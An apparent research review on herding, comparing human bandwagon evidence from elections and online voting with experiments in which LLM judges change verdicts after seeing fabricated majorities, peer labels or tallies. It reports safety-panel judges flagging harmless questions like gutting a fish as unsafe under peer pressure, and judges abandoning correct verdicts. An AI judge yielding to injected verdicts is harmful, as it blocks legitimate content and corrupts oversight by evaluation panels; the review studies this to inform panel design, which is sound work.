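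The most detailed field evidence of switching comes from Brazil's 2018 presidential election. New fingerprint readers failed often enough that people were still queuing when the polls closed. They could still vote, and at 7 p.m. Brasília time officials started publishing results, which showed Jair Bolsonaro well ahead. *Casting ballots when knowing results* (Araújo and Gatto, 2022) compares voting machines that closed after 7 p.m. with machines that closed earlier. In the first round, Bolsonaro's share was 5.7 points higher on the late machines, while the second- and third-placed candidates' shares were 7.4 and 2.0 points lower. In the runoff, his share was 11.8 points higher on the late machines.

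The design addresses several alternative explanations. Nobody could join the queue after closing time, so the news couldn't have drawn in extra Bolsonaro supporters, and Araújo and Gatto adjusted for turnout in case his opponents gave up and left. Voters couldn't have been abandoning a trailing third candidate, because a runoff has only two. Machines that closed late but before 7 p.m. showed no swing to Bolsonaro, so queuing itself doesn't seem to explain the result. The remaining explanations are that voters wanted to back the winner or that they learned from other people's votes, and these can't be told apart from vote totals alone.

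The size of the effect is much less certain. These are the estimated gains for Bolsonaro, in percentage points, from different versions of the comparison.

| Machines compared | First round | Runoff |
|---|---|---|
| All, adjusting for turnout, age, sex and schooling | 5.7 | 11.8 |
| All, without those adjustments | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| Only machines with at least one fingerprint failure | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| All except those in the state of Acre | 6.4 | 49.9 |

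A 50-point swing isn't believable. Leaving out Acre also makes the runoff estimate ten times less precise, which suggests that nearly all the late machines in that round were there. Acre's polls close at exactly 7 p.m. Brasília time, so a machine that stayed open one extra minute counts as exposed to the results, even if only one person voted in that minute. Acre was also one of Bolsonaro's strongest states, so the runoff figure may partly reflect local politics. That is unfortunate because the runoff was supposed to rule out strategic desertion.

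The first-round estimate is steadier, but it averages over every vote on a late machine, including those cast before 7 p.m. Nobody knows what share were cast after that. If a quarter were, the estimate implies that Bolsonaro's support among those late voters was about 23 points higher than it would otherwise have been. If a tenth were, it implies a difference of 57 points, which is hard to believe.

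The estimate also depends on a straight-line trend. Bolsonaro's share fell by about 0.065 points for each extra minute that a machine stayed open, and the 5.7-point gain is measured relative to that trend. On these figures, his share on a machine in Brasília's time zone that closed just after 7 p.m., two hours late, would be about 2 points lower than on a similar machine that closed on time. Voters may well have moved toward the leader in the first round, but the data don't show how many did, or whether some were just abandoning a candidate who had no chance of winning.

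Morton and colleagues looked for switching in France too, with far less data. They compared the national leader's margin in the western territories with the same candidate's margin elsewhere. Before the reform, the two margins rose together. Afterwards, each extra point of lead elsewhere was associated with a lead about four points smaller in the west. The researchers interpret this reversal as the end of a bandwagon effect.

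But only four rounds of voting took place after the reform. The right's candidate won both rounds in 2007, and the left's won both in 2012. The leads were larger in 2007. Territories that leaned left would show the same reversal, whatever their voters knew. Even if the effect is real, it could come from higher turnout among the leader's supporters, without anyone switching candidates, as Morton and colleagues acknowledge.

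Desertion is easier to see in Meredith and Malhotra's study of California's 2008 presidential primary, as described by Morton and colleagues. Some small precincts had to vote entirely by mail, while voters elsewhere could wait until election day. Candidates who had already dropped out got more votes in the mail-only precincts. Waiting evidently helped people avoid wasting a vote, which they could do without admiring the winner.

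### Learning from early results

American presidential primaries take place over several months, so voters in later states know who won the earlier ones. *Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries* (Knight and Schiff, 2010) used daily polls to measure how people responded to these results in 2004. In their model, a candidate gains momentum by doing better than expected, since an expected win gives later voters no new information. John Kerry's surprising early wins took support from Howard Dean, and early voters had up to five times as much influence on the choice of candidate as late voters.

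The focus on surprises helps to isolate learning, because someone who just likes winners should respond to an expected win as well. But an unexpected win also brings news coverage and makes a candidate look more likely to succeed, so some voters may have left Dean because he no longer seemed to have a chance. The fivefold figure also depends on how accurately the model estimates what people expected.

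In *Knockout blows or the status quo* (2019), Clinton and colleagues used more than 325,000 interviews to test whether results in the 2016 primaries changed people's preferences beyond trends already under way. They found "scant evidence" of such momentum. *The momentum myth* (2019), Vanderbilt University's summary of the research, concludes that a different order of states wouldn't have produced different nominees.

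Both results could be right. Learning should matter most when people know little about the options, and by 2016 many voters already had firm opinions of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. But the studies also define momentum differently, so what voters knew may not explain the whole difference.

Studies of scheduling polls have much larger samples, but the stakes are lower. On Doodle, an online scheduling tool, people mark the meeting times that suit them, and in an open poll they can see everyone's earlier answers. Yaish and colleagues report that Zou, Meir and Parkes (2015) analysed 345,000 open polls and found that votes correlate positively with earlier ones. Romero and colleagues (2017) studied more than 1.3 million polls and found that early voters influence the result more than late voters.

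As with a unanimous panel, agreement alone doesn't show that anyone followed anyone else. If a whole office is free on Thursday afternoon, the tenth person will probably mark the same times as the first nine. Even someone who does give way to the majority may mark the time that suits six colleagues to help arrange the meeting, rather than because they believe the six know more.

Blockchain governance is closer to an election with a running count. Messias and colleagues (2023) studied Compound, a lending service whose token holders vote on proposed changes, and found that proposals took 1.64 days on average to reach the minimum number of votes. Yaish and colleagues report that Messias and colleagues also found that voting costs affect turnout, and raised the possibility that voters wait to see how others vote and then copy them. This is a plausible reason to expect herding, but it doesn't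 show how many votes herding changes.

### Do late votes add anything new?

Wikipedia's elections for administrators, the editors with extra powers, run for about a week. Votes are public and signed, and nearly all come with a short written reason, so researchers can study what a late vote adds beyond one more name. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, analysed 198,275 votes from 4,003 elections between 2003 and 2013. They used word lists to score the reasons, counting "Support, per above" as deferential and reasons that cite particular edits or policies as evidence.

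Gradually, from the first voter to the last, deferential language rose by about 0.12 standard deviations and references to evidence fell by about 0.08. The pattern held when Chen and colleagues allowed for differences between individual voters and between elections, so it isn't just that less diligent people vote later. Late supporting votes therefore still add new scrutiny, but less on average than early ones.

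A large lead doesn't seem to be what makes reasons thin out. They thinned out faster in close elections than in landslides, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if people were deferring to the count. The amount others had already written, especially the amount of evidence, was a much better predictor. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for earlier text, a voter's place in the order made no difference.

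Someone who writes "per above" may have checked the candidate's record and found nothing to add, or may not have looked. Chen and colleagues can't distinguish these cases with their word lists, and they haven't yet compared their scores with human ratings. Their study is evidence that eighty supporting votes can represent far fewer than eighty independent assessments. But it measures only the reasons people give, so it doesn't show whether seeing earlier votes changed how anyone voted.

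The thinner reasons did not lead to visibly worse administrators. Those chosen in elections with more deferential voting were about as active as others and no more likely to lose the role for misconduct. As in the seven-voter example, a public vote can produce a reasonable decision and still make the support for it look stronger than it is.

To measure whether a visible vote changes later ones, researchers have to add or remove it at random. Chen and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) in which a single up-vote raised final ratings. In the Music Lab experiment, visible popularity changed which songs did well. Random assignment rules out the shared-schedule problem because the extra vote is unrelated to the item's quality, but it doesn't show whether people follow because they are learning or because they like to agree.

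### Followers and holdouts

According to Yaish and colleagues, Meir, Gal and Tal (2020) found in controlled online experiments that people reacted to a tally in several ways. Some voted for the leading candidates even when they preferred someone else, while others stuck with their favourite. Because the experimenters knew each participant's preference, they could identify switching directly, which Araújo and Gatto couldn't do with the totals from a voting machine.

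An average doesn't show this kind of difference. Suppose a tally changes 20% of the votes that start out against the leader. Everyone might have a one in five chance of switching, or one person in five might always switch while the others never do. In the second case, most votes are as informative as they would be in a blind vote, and the organiser could fix the problem by finding the followers and asking them first.

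Wikipedia editors also varied. The drop in stated reasons was largest among editors on the edge of the community, while experienced insiders were more likely to keep citing evidence late in a discussion. Chen and colleagues suggest that insiders care more about the outcome. Insiders may also know more about the candidates, which would make it reasonable for them to rely less on what others have written.

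If LLM judges respond to a tally as people do, the human evidence suggests a moderate average shift toward the leader, with large differences between judges. A shift of a few points would be consistent with the steadier field estimates, and no shift would be consistent with the 2016 primaries. If every judge abandoned its solo verdict as soon as it saw a lead, the panel would be behaving quite unlike these voters. Because judges may differ widely, researchers should report a flip rate for each model as well as for the whole panel.

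Tests of LLM judges should also let them avoid taking sides, for example by declaring a tie or abstaining. The clearest effects on people, in France and in the jar experiment, were on whether they voted at all. The jar experiment is also the most similar of these studies to a sequential panel, because its students voted one after another on a question with a right answer and could see the earlier votes. If they had been unable to abstain, as most LLM judges are, the third voters would have had to pick a jar even when the first two votes had already decided the result, and we don't know how many would have agreed with the first two.

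## Do LLM judges change their verdict when they are told what others decided?

Researchers can show an LLM judge the same item with and without others' verdicts and directly measure how much its own verdict changes. They can rarely do this with human voters.

In the experiments below, researchers wrote the other judges' verdicts into the prompt. In all but one experiment, these verdicts were invented, and the majority usually backed the wrong answer. The early leader in a panel of competent judges is usually right, so these experiments measure how strongly a wrong lead influences a judge, but not how often a panel would produce one.

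### One sentence about a majority

The earliest of these tests added to the judge's prompt a single sentence about what most people think. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) traces them to two collections of bias tests. CoBBLEr (Koo et al., 2024) tested for a "bandwagon" effect and five other biases, and found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons across all six. CALM (Ye et al., 2025) covered twelve biases. It measured how often a judge kept its verdict after a change to the prompt, but didn't subtract the verdicts that would have changed anyway on a second run of the same prompt. It also didn't specify which answer the claimed majority preferred.

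In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran CALM's bandwagon test and filled both gaps. They used 439 questions, each with two answers that the source datasets mark as preferred and rejected. They added a sentence below the answers claiming, for example, that 90% of people thought Assistant B had done better. The claimed majority was 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and it always favored the rejected answer. They also sent every original prompt twice to measure how often each judge gave a different verdict the second time.

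One question, for example, is how far the AI assistant is from Paris. The better answer explains that an AI has no physical location, and the worse one is "I am not sure how far I am from Paris." When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was told that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, it still chose the better one and wrote that popularity "is not a measure of accuracy".

Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave a different verdict about 9 times in 100 when the researchers repeated a prompt unchanged, and about 15 times in 100 when they added the majority sentence. Lukassen and colleagues attribute the difference of 6 in 100 (95% confidence interval 3 to 9) to the sentence.

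They count a judge as biased only if that whole interval lies above 5 in 100, because a tiny effect can be statistically significant without mattering much. None of the five LLM judges of 2026, including Qwen3.8-27B, meets that standard. Only GPT-6.1 Sol's interval lies entirely below 5 in 100. The other four responded to the sentence more than chance would explain, and three of them would count as biased if the threshold were 2 in 100.

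The researchers also tested eight typed decision models. A typed decision model returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text, which makes it much cheaper than an ordinary LLM judge. Most are LLMs that a company has retrained for this purpose. Five of the eight showed bandwagon bias by the same rule.

| Judge | Extra verdicts changed, per 100 (95% interval) | Net gain for the answer the majority "preferred", in points |
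|---|---|---|
| **LLM judges, 2024** | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 (11 to 18) | +17 |
| GPT-4o | 3 (1 to 5) | 0 |
| **LLM judges, 2026** | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 (0 to 2) | +1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 (1 to 6) | +5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 (4 to 7) | +7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 (4 to 9) | +8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 (3 to 9) | +9 |
| **Typed decision models, 2026** | | |
| Solar Decide | 3 (0 to 6) | +6 |
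| Tev1 4B | 4 (3 to 6) | +4 |
| D1 | 7 (5 to 9) | +5 |
| Clef Flash | 12 (9 to 15) | +12 |
| Kev 4B | 19 (16 to 22) | +18 |
| Jev 1.13 | 20 (16 to 24) | +22 |
| Perplexity Decider | 26 (22 to 30) | +26 |
| Clef | 27 (23 to 31) | +27 |

The last column is closer to herding as defined here, because it measures net movement toward the leader. It can be larger than the number of extra changes. Qwen3.8-27B changed 15 verdicts per 100, only 6 more than when the prompt was merely repeated, but its net gain was 9. About 12 of the 15 changes must have been toward the named answer and 3 away from it, while the 9 changes under repetition would go both ways and mostly cancel out. The sentence also changed a few of GPT-4o's verdicts, but without moving them toward the majority.

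Four of the five recent LLM judges therefore herded a little, by 5 to 9 points. This is the "moderate average shift" that the steadier human studies would suggest. Little of it seems to come from just adding a sentence, because these judges changed at most 2 extra verdicts in 100 when the extra sentence instead described one of the assistants as a software engineer.

Judges changed their verdicts slightly more often when the claimed majority was larger. The typical LLM judge of 2026 kept 93% of its verdicts when told that a 60% majority disagreed, and 89% when told that a 90% majority did. The typical typed decision model kept 87% and 80%. If the judges had treated the percentage as a count of independent votes, the size of the majority should have mattered far more, since 90 votes to 10 would be overwhelming evidence.

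This setup differs considerably from a sequential panel. The sentence refers to unnamed "people" who may never have read the answers, and it gives a percentage but not the number of people. A judge might reasonably discount such a claim but give weight to a count of four votes from judges like itself.

### Six peers who call a harmless question unsafe

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) found an effect many times larger. Six fairly small open models, mostly from 2024, labeled 1,200 items as safe or unsafe. The items came from six datasets and included questions to chatbots, chatbot replies and descriptions of everyday actions.

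Each model first judged an item alone. It then read that other people had shared their initial answers, saw six lines such as "Ava: My current choice is A", and answered again. In the main condition, all six peers gave the wrong label. In the control condition, the prompt listed six reviewers who all abstained, which separates the effect of the peers' verdicts from the effect of mentioning peers.

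All six models labeled the harmless question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when judging alone, and all six labeled it unsafe when told that six peers had done so. Three of them also raised their harm rating from 0 to 8 out of 10. Llama-3.1-8B changed its label to "unsafe" but still rated the harm at 0, so the new label didn't reflect a new assessment of the question.

The pattern held across the harmless items. A false alarm means calling a harmless item unsafe, and a majority is at least four of the six judges.

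| False alarms | Judging alone | Six peers abstain | Six peers say "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 36.4% | 56.5% | 87.5% |
| Majority of six judges | 21.6% | 43.0% | 100% |

The majority flagged all 1,483 harmless cases, counting repeated runs, although the average judge flagged only 87.5%. This can happen when one judge differs from the rest. If five judges always flag harmless cases and the sixth does so a quarter of the time, the average is 87.5% and the majority is always wrong. The results are close to this, since Qwen2.5-32B moved far less than the others. Hu and Qu also checked how often the majority would be wrong if the judges erred independently, each at its own rate after reading the peers' verdicts, and the answer almost exactly matched the observed rate. The vote failed because the message had already led nearly every judge to the wrong verdict.

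In the control condition, six reviewers who gave no verdict still raised the average judge's false-alarm rate by 20 points, from 36.4% to 56.5%. Hu and Qu therefore measure the effect of the peers' verdicts from 56.5%, which makes it 31 points instead of 51. Perhaps the presence of other reviewers, or simply having to answer again, suggests to these models that something is wrong with the item.

#### More peers, and a tally instead of names

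Hu and Qu also varied how many peers gave the wrong label. Qwen2.5-7B responded most gradually. Among harmless items that it had first called safe, it switched on 6% when no peer objected, 29% when one did, 35% with three, 52% with four and 91% with six. Llama-3.1-8B reached 96% with two. Both models switched more often even when the objectors were not a majority of the six peers.

The other two models in this test, Mistral-7B and gemma-2-9B, switched verdicts on every item even when no peer objected, so they can't show how the number of objecting peers matters. The smooth average curve for the four models therefore reflects changes in only two of them. Mistral-7B's result is also hard to reconcile with another of Hu and Qu's tests, in which it flagged only 22% of one dataset's harmless questions when the peers abstained.

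The test most relevant to an interim tally replaced the six named, first-person statements with a vote count. In the three models whose false-alarm rates could still rise, the count raised them to 100%. That was an increase of 65 to 82 points over the control, compared with 51 to 78 points for the original wording. A tally alone was therefore enough to sway these judges.

#### A pull mostly in one direction

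When the peers disagreed with the verdict that a judge gave in the control condition, the judge switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time and to "safe" only 17% of the time. The judges were therefore not simply copying their peers, since that would have made them switch as readily to "safe" as to "unsafe".

The averages combine very different judges. Mistral-7B accepted 99% of pushes toward "unsafe" and 2% of pushes toward "safe". Qwen2.5-7B accepted more than 95% of both, the only one of the six to follow its peers in both directions. Qwen2.5-32B rarely followed them, accepting 11% of pushes toward "unsafe" and 17% toward "safe". OLMo-2-7B already called everything unsafe in the control condition, so peer verdicts could not push it further in that direction.

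This asymmetry explains why the panel's errors were so lopsided. When peers called harmful items safe, the average judge missed 22% of them, up from 8%, but the majority vote missed only 8%, up from 6%, because too few judges gave way to outvote the rest. On a panel that screens content, the same peer pressure would therefore block many harmless posts but let through few extra harmful ones.

#### Four OpenAI models, four different results

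In a smaller test, Hu and Qu gave four OpenAI models the same treatment, with about 40 harmless items in most cells. In the control condition, each model switched to unsafe on fewer than 10% of the items it had first called safe.

| Model | Questions with chatbot replies | Questions that only look unsafe | Everyday actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 78% | 95% |
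| GPT-4.1 mini | 12% | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58% | 30% | 12% |

GPT-5.4 mini, a reasoning model from March 2026, changed its verdict more often when told what others decided than the older GPT-4.1 mini did on two of the three datasets. Samples of 40 are small, but the gap between 58% and 12% is too large to be due to chance. A panel's designer can't assume that a newer model will resist this influence, or that a model that resists it on one kind of item will resist it on another.

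### A score or label from an earlier round

A judge that sees one earlier verdict is in the position of judge 2 in a sequential panel. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested something close to this with a line that gave the judge a prior score. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts, including summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, always below the pass mark of 4, and told the judge that the text was a revision.

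Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with this information than without it. The average shift was largest for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, at −0.71 points, followed by GPT-4.1 at −0.41. It was −0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear shift. Small changes in score can matter near a pass mark, and the pass rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1.

The value of the earlier score doesn't fully explain the shift. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when also shown an attempt number and a prior score. Whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference, though a judge using it as evidence should have scored the text lower after a 1.0. On a summary about relativity, however, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's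 own score by about 0.27. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to have used the content of the earlier verdict when scoring the summary, but reacted only to the presence of one when scoring the creative piece.

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran a second experiment with labels, which are closer to votes. A company's system sorts text-message campaigns into three classes by whether they comply with the rules, and human reviewers had supplied the correct class for each. For 219 messages, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label as the earlier verdict. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. It switched to the wrong label it was shown on 17 (10%) of the 167 messages it had classified correctly on its own.

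Some of those 17 might have changed in a plain rerun, which the researchers didn't do. The share of all messages given the wrong label in question is a safer figure. It rose 7 points, from 11% to 19%. That rise is about the same as Lukassen and colleagues found for their recent LLM judges, although the model, task and source of the verdict were all different.

For another 222 messages, the earlier verdict was a real mistake by the company's previous classifier. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these mistakes when it couldn't see the earlier verdict and 11% when it could. Later judges in a panel are supposed to catch the errors of earlier ones, and here showing the earlier verdict halved the number caught.

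### Judges who read a discussion first

All the judges discussed so far saw a verdict on the item they were judging. In some systems, a judge instead sees what other models said about the question while one of them was writing the answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate the same answer from 1 to 5 twice, once with only the question and answer, and once with the views of six named people added. The six people all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly.

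The answers came from models that had read the same six views before writing. The questions came from three standard benchmarks, 500 from each. Four open models judged the answers to all three, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini also rated the answers to TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B rated answers higher when the people shown to it were right and lower when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did the reverse. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed on these questions, though it behaved like Mistral-7B on the other two benchmarks.

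The measure can't show whether Mistral-7B followed the group while the other judges went against it. Suppose six people claim that swallowed gum stays in the body for years, and the answer under review repeats the claim. A judge that follows the group will raise its rating. If the answer instead correctly rejects the claim, a judge that goes against the group may also raise its rating, because the answer looks good beside six bad ones. Wrong peers lead to a higher rating in both cases, and Guerra and colleagues' statistical model can't distinguish them because it doesn't record whether the answer agrees with the group. To measure herding, they would have to separate the answers that agree with the group from those that don't.

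Their result still matters for anyone who averages several judges. If the same context pushes one judge up and another down, the average may look stable even though the context affected both. Agreement among the four open models was also low before they saw any discussion. They gave correct answers an average score of 3.9 and wrong answers 2.3, compared with 4.9 and 1.6 when the researchers supplied the correct answer. Judges that can't easily tell correct answers from wrong ones have more reason to consider others' verdicts, whether they then move toward those verdicts or away from them.

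### Why the results differ so much

The gap between Lukassen and colleagues' recent LLM judges and Hu and Qu's open models is too large to be due to chance. The two experiments differ in the models, the wording, the supposed source of the verdicts, how much the models could reason, and the type of item. Some comparisons within single studies help separate the effects of these differences.

#### Newer models

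The models' age explains part of the gap. Hu and Qu's judges were mostly small models from 2024, and in Lukassen and colleagues' test GPT-3.5 Turbo herded much more than any 2026 LLM judge. But in the same test, GPT-4o, from May 2024, showed no net movement toward the majority, and some recent typed decision models herded even more than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Both teams tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the model's age can't explain the difference between their results. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, it initially preferred the better answer in about 56% of the comparisons, and the majority sentence moved 17% of all verdicts to the worse one. By a rough calculation, it abandoned three in ten of its good verdicts. In Hu and Qu's test, it abandoned all 96.

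Results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a current model tested in two studies, also support this conclusion. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how three 2026 models decide refund and claim requests under written rules. Each request came with three nearly identical past cases and their recorded decisions. The researchers changed only those decisions, from three denials to three approvals. Claude Haiku 5.5, which barely reacted to a claimed majority in Lukassen and colleagues' test, approved 31 percentage points more requests. The increase was 31 to 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 to 54 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, depending on the set of policies.

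These figures combine a push in each direction, so the shift from a baseline with no past cases would be smaller. The researchers also chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A past case also differs from a vote on the same item, because a refund desk may want its decisions to be consistent, which makes following the record partly reasonable. Still, the experiment shows that current models can react to other verdicts.

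#### A cautious option

Hu and Qu's largest effects all came when the peers pushed toward "unsafe", the cautious verdict. A choice between two answers has no cautious option, so judges have no similar lean for the peers to trigger. When the peers pushed toward "safe", five of Hu and Qu's six judges gave way in 18% of cases or fewer, which is much closer to the figures for the majority sentence. It is a plausible conjecture that this asymmetry explains much of the gap between the two studies, but nobody has tested the same judges with the same peers on both kinds of task. If it is right, panels for content moderation are at greater risk than panels that compare answers.

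#### Wording and layout

Hu and Qu tested three wordings of the peers' message and found a large effect with each, so the effect doesn't depend on the names and phrases they first chose. But in all three, they asked the judge to answer again after others had answered. Lukassen and colleagues instead put their sentence into a fresh prompt, along with an instruction to be objective and to ignore the order, length and authorship of the answers. The 20-point rise with silent reviewers suggests that the request to answer again may cause some of the effect, although Hu and Qu didn't test that request separately.

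Layout can change the effect of the majority sentence even when the wording stays the same. Lukassen and colleagues sent each typed decision model the sentence in several formats. It raised Clef's probability for the worse answer by 0.26 on average when it followed the answers in one block of text, the format used for the table above, but by only 0.07 when it had its own labelled field. Perplexity Decider's probability rose by nearly the same amount in both formats (0.19 and 0.16).

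#### The source of the verdict

A judge has better reason to heed six colleagues who have examined the item than an unspecified 90% of people. This might explain why the majority sentence had so little effect on recent LLM judges, but none of these studies tested it by attributing the same verdicts to the public in one condition and to fellow judges in another.

Yao and colleagues tested whether it matters how closely an earlier decision relates to the item. When the three past cases were near-copies of the request, changing their recorded decisions moved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 43 points. When they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the shift was only 9 points. This suggests the model doesn't just repeat any verdict it finds in the prompt. Judges in a sequential panel see votes on the same item, which are as relevant as earlier decisions can be,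 so the shift there may be closer to 43 points than to 9.

#### Room to reason

The ordinary LLM judges in Lukassen and colleagues' test wrote a short explanation before giving a verdict. Hu and Qu's judges replied with a letter and some ratings, and the typed decision models wrote nothing. These last two groups changed their verdicts most, and neither had room to explain why they might disagree with the majority.

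The sharpest comparison is between Qwen3.8-27B and two models built from it, Perplexity Decider and Cloudflare's Clef. The majority sentence changed 26 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for Perplexity Decider and 27 for Clef, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B. But Perplexity and Cloudflare had retrained the model and changed how it receives questions and returns answers, and Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that any of these changes could explain the difference.

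Two studies varied the reasoning alone, with different results. Yao and colleagues found that letting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash think before deciding reduced the effect of the recorded decisions from 55 to 38 points. Thinking also made the model much stricter, so many requests were no longer close calls. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that asking GPT-4.1 to assess each criterion before scoring made the shift on one summary larger, from −0.43 to −0.63 points. Guerra and colleagues also cite work by Wang and colleagues in which reasoning models remained susceptible to majority opinions. Reasoning may reduce the influence of others' verdicts, but it doesn't eliminate it.

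#### Close calls

A judge that is nearly undecided is easier to sway. Lukassen and colleagues could check this directly because typed decision models report a probability with each verdict. Across most of their bias tests, the models changed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9.

Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash past cases modelled on other requests. The recorded decisions moved its approval rate by 13 points on requests it decided inconsistently and by roughly zero on those it always denied. But when the past cases were near-copies of the request, they moved GPT-5.6 Luna by 27 points even on requests it had decided the same way six times out of six.

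Hu and Qu's judges did the opposite, switching on 86% of the harmless items they had first rated 0 out of 10 for harm and on 65% of those they had rated higher. These figures combine six judges, so the difference may partly reflect which judges give zeros rather than which items are easy. Even so, showing the tally only on easy items wouldn't be safe with judges like these, because six wrong votes overturned most of the verdicts that looked most secure.

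## What happens when the tally is made of the models' own votes?

In a live panel, each judge's vote is added to the tally that later judges see, so a small early lead can grow if later judges follow it. This can't happen when researchers write the tally themselves, because a judge's verdict then has no effect on what other judges see.

The lead won't necessarily keep growing. According to *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019), a wrong option holds its lead only if later voters pick it at least as often as earlier voters did. Suppose 15% of people would choose A on their own, but by chance 95% of the early voters chose it. If later voters give equal weight to their own preference and the tally, they choose A 55% of the time, halfway between 15% and 95%. Once there are as many later voters as early ones, A's overall share has fallen to 75%. The next voters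 choose A 45% of the time, and the lead continues to fade, which van de Rijt calls self-correction. A lead should fade in the same way among the recent LLM judges that barely reacted to a claimed 90% majority, because they chose the option it favoured far less than 90% of the time.

A panel may finish voting before the correction happens, though. Suppose five judges are each wrong 15% of the time when alone, and they all give equal weight to their own reading and the tally. If judge 1 is wrong, judge 2 is wrong 57.5% of the time. If judge 1 is right, judge 2 is wrong only 7.5% of the time. Overall, each judge is still wrong 15% of the time, but the panel's majority is wrong 10.8% of the time, four times the 2.7% rate of a blind panel. With thousands of judges, the same rule would almost always produce the right majority.

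### Four models voting on one another's answers

Tian and colleagues ran the closest test of a live tally, using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. At each step, a model either proposed a new answer or voted for an existing one. The models didn't wait for each other, so a fast one could vote first. A new answer cancelled all earlier votes, and the other models then reconsidered. Once every model had voted, the answer with the most votes won.

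When the tally was hidden, the answer that received the first vote won on 54.1% of the questions. When the tally was visible, it won on 67.8%. The first figure is high because the first vote counts toward the result and because a good answer attracts votes whether or not the tally is visible. Only the difference of 13.7 percentage points is evidence of herding. Tian and colleagues report no margin of error, but treating the two conditions as separate samples of 198 questions gives a rough 95% interval of 4 to 23 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

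The rise also varied by model. It was 9 points for Grok 4, 11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 40 for GPT-5, which went from 40.0% to 80.0%. GPT-5's round percentages could come from as few as five questions in each condition, and Tian and colleagues don't give the number.

GPT-5's own voting may help explain the jump. With the tally hidden, it cast 81% of its votes for its own answer, so the first vote for a GPT-5 answer may often have come from GPT-5 itself. Such a vote is weak evidence because it presumably repeats the judgment that produced the answer. If the other models treated it as independent support, they gave it too much weight. They did pay attention to the count, according to their logs. One model justified its choice on the grounds that an answer "has already received the majority of votes".

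The experiment doesn't show whether following the tally made the group less accurate, because Tian and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the visible tally. In their main test, the group answered 87.4% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the best single model (85.9%). Three of the four models answered about 85% correctly on their own, so the first vote probably went to a correct answer in most cases, and following it may have done little harm. Still, a group can lose correct answers by following the tally. In the main test, at least one model had the right answer on 95.5% of the questions, so the group missed about 16 questions that one of its members had answered correctly.

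Persuasion may also explain some of the effect, since the visible record included reasons. Models defending their own answers might be less likely to change their votes than judges with no answer of their own.

### The Music Lab

A larger experiment shows LLMs only a count, without reasons. It copies the Music Lab experiment on people, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

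They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

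Running eight worlds at once shows how the same contest would have turned out with different early voters, which a real election can't show. Different songs succeeded in different worlds, which wouldn't have happened if only quality mattered. The successful songs were also more dominant than when visitors saw no counts. Songs that were popular among people who saw no counts rarely did very badly, and unpopular ones rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. These effects were stronger in a second experiment, in which the site ranked the songs by downloads instead of arranging them at random in a grid.

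Van de Rijt reanalysed the data and found that the worlds were largely self-correcting. As more people took part, the gap between a song's popularity and its quality shrank, and it was still shrinking when the experiment ended. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), a follow-up with 12,207 people, tested a harder case by inverting the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the best songs eventually recovered.

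### The same experiment with 168,480 agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated Music Lab with 13 language models. For each model, they created 17 worlds: one with 1,440 agents who saw no counts, eight with 720 agents who saw counts beside songs in random order, and eight with 720 agents who saw the songs ranked by their counts.

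Each agent was a fresh run of the model with a persona that specified an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. The agent read 48 song titles and picked four, then read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each song. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn. The songs were made with an AI music generator, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

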